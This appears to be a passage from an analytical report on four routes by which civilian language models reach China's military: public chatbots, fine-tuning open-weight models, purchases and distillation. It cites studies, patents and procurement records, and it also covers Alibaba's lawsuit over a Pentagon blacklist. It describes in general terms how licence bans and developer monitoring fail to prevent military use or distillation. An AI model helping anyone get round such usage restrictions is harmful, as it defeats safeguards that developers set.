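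Alibaba's case matters more for Baidu because the Pentagon gave the same reasons for both companies. Alibaba sued in San Jose, California, on 23 June, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026). It argues that the Pentagon acted without proper evidence or explanation and violated its rights to free speech and due process. It also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. The Pentagon produced its file on the decision on 30 July. Suing would be one way for Baidu to obtain a similar file and find out whether the Ernie Bot study played any part.

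The court has so far ruled only on the lobbying restriction. In July the Pentagon agreed to pause the restriction for Alibaba. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause would end when Judge Eumi Lee ruled or 60 days after a hearing, whichever came first. Lee held the hearing on 27 August and ruled on 26 October, the sixtieth day. She ordered the government to stop enforcing the restriction against companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). Alibaba remains on the list while the rest of its suit continues, and the reported order does not cover Baidu's lobbyists.

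## How do civilian language models reach the Chinese military?

A civilian language model can reach the Chinese military in four ways. Military researchers can type questions into a public chatbot, as the university team did with Ernie Bot. They can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of specialised data. They can train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The PLA can also buy a product that contains a language model. Only a purchase needs anyone's agreement, and the company that agrees may not have developed the model.

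| Route | What the military user needs | Must the developer know? | What could limit it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | An account and an internet connection | No | Identity checks, closed accounts | Papers, including the Ernie Bot study |
| Fine-tuning | A downloaded model, computers, military data | No | Very little once the model is public | Papers, patent applications |
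| Purchase | A budget and a willing seller | The seller must; the model's developer need not | Refusal to sell, sanctions on the seller | Tenders, contract notices, company reports |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, computers | No | Monitoring, closed accounts | Papers, patent applications |

### What the documents can show

Most of the evidence comes from documents published by the PLA, its researchers and its suppliers. A paper shows what researchers tried or, as in most of the Ernie Bot paper, what they would like to try. A patent application describes a design that nobody may have built. A tender, in which a PLA unit invites companies to bid, shows what the unit wants. A contract notice shows who won the work, but not what the winner delivered. None of these proves that a system is in service. That would take evidence of soldiers using it, such as a unit's report on an exercise.

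*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looked to the researchers like experimentation, with low expectations for any single project. They could not tell from the requests whether the PLA had obtained a workable system as a result.

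Public records of the Chinese military's AI purchases usually end with the bidding results. In November 2024, for example, a body that probably belonged to the PLA asked for a generative AI system to detect early signs of infectious disease in online data. The bidding results, published in December, ranked a Beijing company called Zhongke Wenge first. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, traces the project to that point. The results identify a likely supplier, but they cannot show whether its system worked.

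Haver also warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work. Secret programmes, however, don't appear in public documents. Papers and tenders can therefore make the PLA look either more or less advanced than it is.

### What the PLA wants and what it distrusts

Haver read PLA newspaper articles, research papers, patent applications and procurement records to find out how the PLA wanted to use generative AI in intelligence work. Much of the PLA's interest was in open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news sites and social media. The PLA wanted tools that could sort and summarise this material, write reports, answer questions, give early warnings and help commanders decide. It hoped these tools would make the work faster, more accurate and cheaper. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision-support systems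 as a way to make up for its officers' weaknesses.

PLA writers also had serious doubts. An August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, compared large models to encyclopaedias and said they cannot replace fresh intelligence because they can only look things up in their training data. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institution, warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like technology in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Others worried that models would invent answers and that foreign agencies would use AI to plant convincing fakes. There was also too little suitable military text for training, partly because it is difficult to train a model on state secrets.

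Haver also warns that developers who want to sell to the PLA have a reason to make their models conform to Communist Party doctrine. Such models could reinforce the habit of assuming the worst about foreign actors, which observers already report in China's intelligence services, making miscalculation and escalation more likely.

She concluded that the PLA and the defence industry were probably giving priority to models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks, because general-purpose models were not good enough. Sun and colleagues had similarly found Ernie Bot's answers too general. A unit that handles secrets also needs a model that runs on its own computers, because a public chatbot does not offer secrecy.

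### Asking a public chatbot

A public chatbot is still the cheapest and quickest option, and the military can use one without the company's knowledge. Baidu could check its users' identities and close military researchers' accounts, but it has little incentive to, because Chinese policy encourages companies to help the armed forces. The US government has no practical way to stop a Chinese officer from using a Chinese chatbot.

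The officer cannot safely include real plans or unit positions in a prompt, because the prompt travels to the company's servers. Sun and colleagues didn't face this problem because the battles in their study took place in 1986 and 1991. The same method would be much riskier in a headquarters during a war.

The university study is good evidence that Chinese military researchers have used Ernie Bot. An institute of the Academy of Military Sciences also named Ernie Bot in a patent application it filed in September 2024, for a system that summarises open-source intelligence. According to Haver, the application refers to using Ernie Bot and an older Baidu model, along with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and three Google DeepMind models called Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. But Google DeepMind never released those three to the public, so the inventors almost certainly didn't use them.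 The list looks more like a survey of well-known models than a record of what the institute ran, so it is weak evidence that the institute used Ernie Bot.

### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Fine-tuning an open-weight model lets researchers keep their data secret, because they can download the model and train it on any data they like on a computer disconnected from the internet. They need far fewer graphics chips and engineers, and far less suitable data, than they would to build a model from scratch. In one common method, low-rank adaptation, researchers add small sets of numbers to the model's existing layers and train only those, which saves time and money.

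The best-known military example is ChatBIT, which researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described in a 2024 paper. They started from Llama 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had introduced in early 2023. To help it discuss military subjects and assist with open-source intelligence, they trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogue records, according to Reuters. That was tiny compared with Llama's original training text of about a trillion tokens, or word fragments.

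The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also built on Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT scored higher on two measures, BLEU and ROUGE. It also gave better answers to sample questions. When asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. The researchers argued that their model was ready to answer military questions and support operations.

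This comparison is a weak basis for such a claim. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference text. Computer scientists designed them for translations and summaries, and an answer can score well while getting an important fact wrong. A model trained on military dialogues would also probably match the wording of a military reference answer more closely than a general chatbot would. Vicuna was more than a year behind the best models by the time of the comparison. Cheung writes that it reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, but its developers had claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

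According to Haver, the ChatBIT researchers wrote that current language models produce too much fabricated information to be suitable for direct use in open-source intelligence. Neither she nor Cheung cites any evidence that a PLA unit put ChatBIT into service.

Other projects began with Chinese models. In October 2024 a research academy of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, applied for a patent on a military model for intelligence work, and received it in May 2025. The design is based on ChatGLM, an open model family from the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The academy proposed to fine-tune it on material including reports from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite images. Nobody could safely paste such material into a public chatbot. The patent shows what the academy planned, but Haver did not assess whether the technical claims in such documents were true.

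Developers can do very little about this kind of use. Llama's licence forbids military applications, but Meta cannot see how a Chinese military institute uses the model on its own computers or recall copies that people have already downloaded. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". Export controls also work poorly on something that anyone can download.

Even if the US banned the publication of new models, the PLA could still use Chinese ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese AI laboratories now publish their models' weights. Beijing could restrict these releases, but it has no obvious reason to keep the models from its own armed forces.

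### Buying a product

Purchases are better documented. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. Of the 338 that had won at least two contracts, the researchers classified 243, nearly three quarters, as "nontraditional vendors". These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

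Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were still state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. State-owned companies also won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000 compared with $170,000 for nontraditional vendors. CETC, the defence electronics group, won 90 contracts. Five of them, including one worth $5.1 million for a big-data information system, went to the institute that had opened a joint laboratory with Baidu in 2018.

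These figures don't measure how many civilian language models the PLA bought. McFaul and colleagues counted drones, robots, virtual reality and data processing as AI-related. Their "nontraditional vendors" were all companies that did not report being state-owned, including any that specialised in weapons. One of their examples, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a combat drone. The researchers also had no access to secret contracts, and they say their collection may not represent everything the PLA buys.

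Of the two companies in the Ernie Bot study, iFlytek has the clearer link to military sales. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. Spark does not appear in any of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe. Baidu is not among the leading suppliers they discuss, which is consistent with its denials but doesn't rule out a sale, because they describe only a small fraction of the winners.

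The clearest sign of military demand for a particular language model came in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released two powerful open-weight models. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents from the PLA and the defence industry. Her total includes repeated references to the same document, so there were fewer separate projects. The earliest references dated from February. Far fewer documents mentioned competitors such as Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters later counted about a dozen 2025 tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News.

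DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that DeepSeek sold anything. Another company can build a product on one of the models and sell it to the PLA without telling DeepSeek. TRS, a Chinese data company, appears to have done roughly this. Haver reports that TRS built its own model on a DeepSeek model, then made a version of it for open-source intelligence. In its annual report for 2024, TRS listed the PLA's National Defence University and National University of Defense Technology among that version's customers. The annual report is stronger evidence than a tender because it lists existing customers, but it is still the seller's account, and it doesn't establish how the two universities use the product or how well it works.

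A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so, according to The Jerusalem Post. The procurement documents do not show whether DeepSeek acted willingly, since the PLA could have used its models whether or not it did. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions, DroneXL (2025) reported.

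In February 2025, Norinco also unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 km/h. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) describes it as "powered by DeepSeek". The public launch doesn't show that the PLA has bought the vehicle, or how much of the driving depends on a language model.

A company can refuse to sell directly to the PLA, and a government can punish it for selling. But American sanctions do more to cut a Chinese company off from US technology than to stop it from selling to the Chinese military. Although iFlytek had been on the US trade blacklist since 2019, its former subsidiary still became a leading supplier. McFaul and colleagues found that most of the nontraditional vendors were not under US sanctions.

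### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets researchers copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the model itself. They put many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the useful answers and train a smaller "student" model on them. The student can then run on local computers without the teacher.

Developers can train a model further with only a few thousand answers from another model. In a civilian project in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story. OpenAI would probably find it hard to pick out a few thousand questions from its ordinary traffic.

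Military researchers also work on distillation. In August 2026, Reuters reported on its review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject, most of them compiled by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) argues that the most valuable ability to gain from distillation is step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive to build and the one in which American laboratories have the clearest lead.

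In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing, considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work entirely inside military networks. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes the code as sensitive. It is unclear how sensitive the code was, since GPT-3.5 runs on an American company's servers. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that monitors social media.

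Some of the 80 documents describe engineers using distillation to shrink their own models to fit on small devices, rather than to copy American language models. The National University of Defense Technology used it to fit an image-processing model onto drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences used it for target recognition in simulated operations at sea. These projects may matter more in a battle than a chatbot does, but they provide little evidence about whether civilian language models have reached the PLA. Both projects are also known from papers, so they are not evidence of equipment in service.

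The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. Anthropic also told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. By spring 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating against unauthorised distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Fudan University. These measures make copying harder, but they cannot erase answers that researchers have already saved or prevent distillation from open-weight models.

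Governments have made less progress. Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reported in November. Supporters of stronger action argue on Just Security, an American law and policy site, that apart from protecting its companies, Washington has a security interest in keeping these abilities out of Chinese military systems.

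Distillation also has technical limits. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that it transfers "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system", which still leaves developers dependent on the most advanced models. PLA researchers have begun to worry about foreign use of the same technique. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper that described how outsiders could extract a model's abilities without access to its parameters and proposed ways to hide the logic that its answers reveal, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*.
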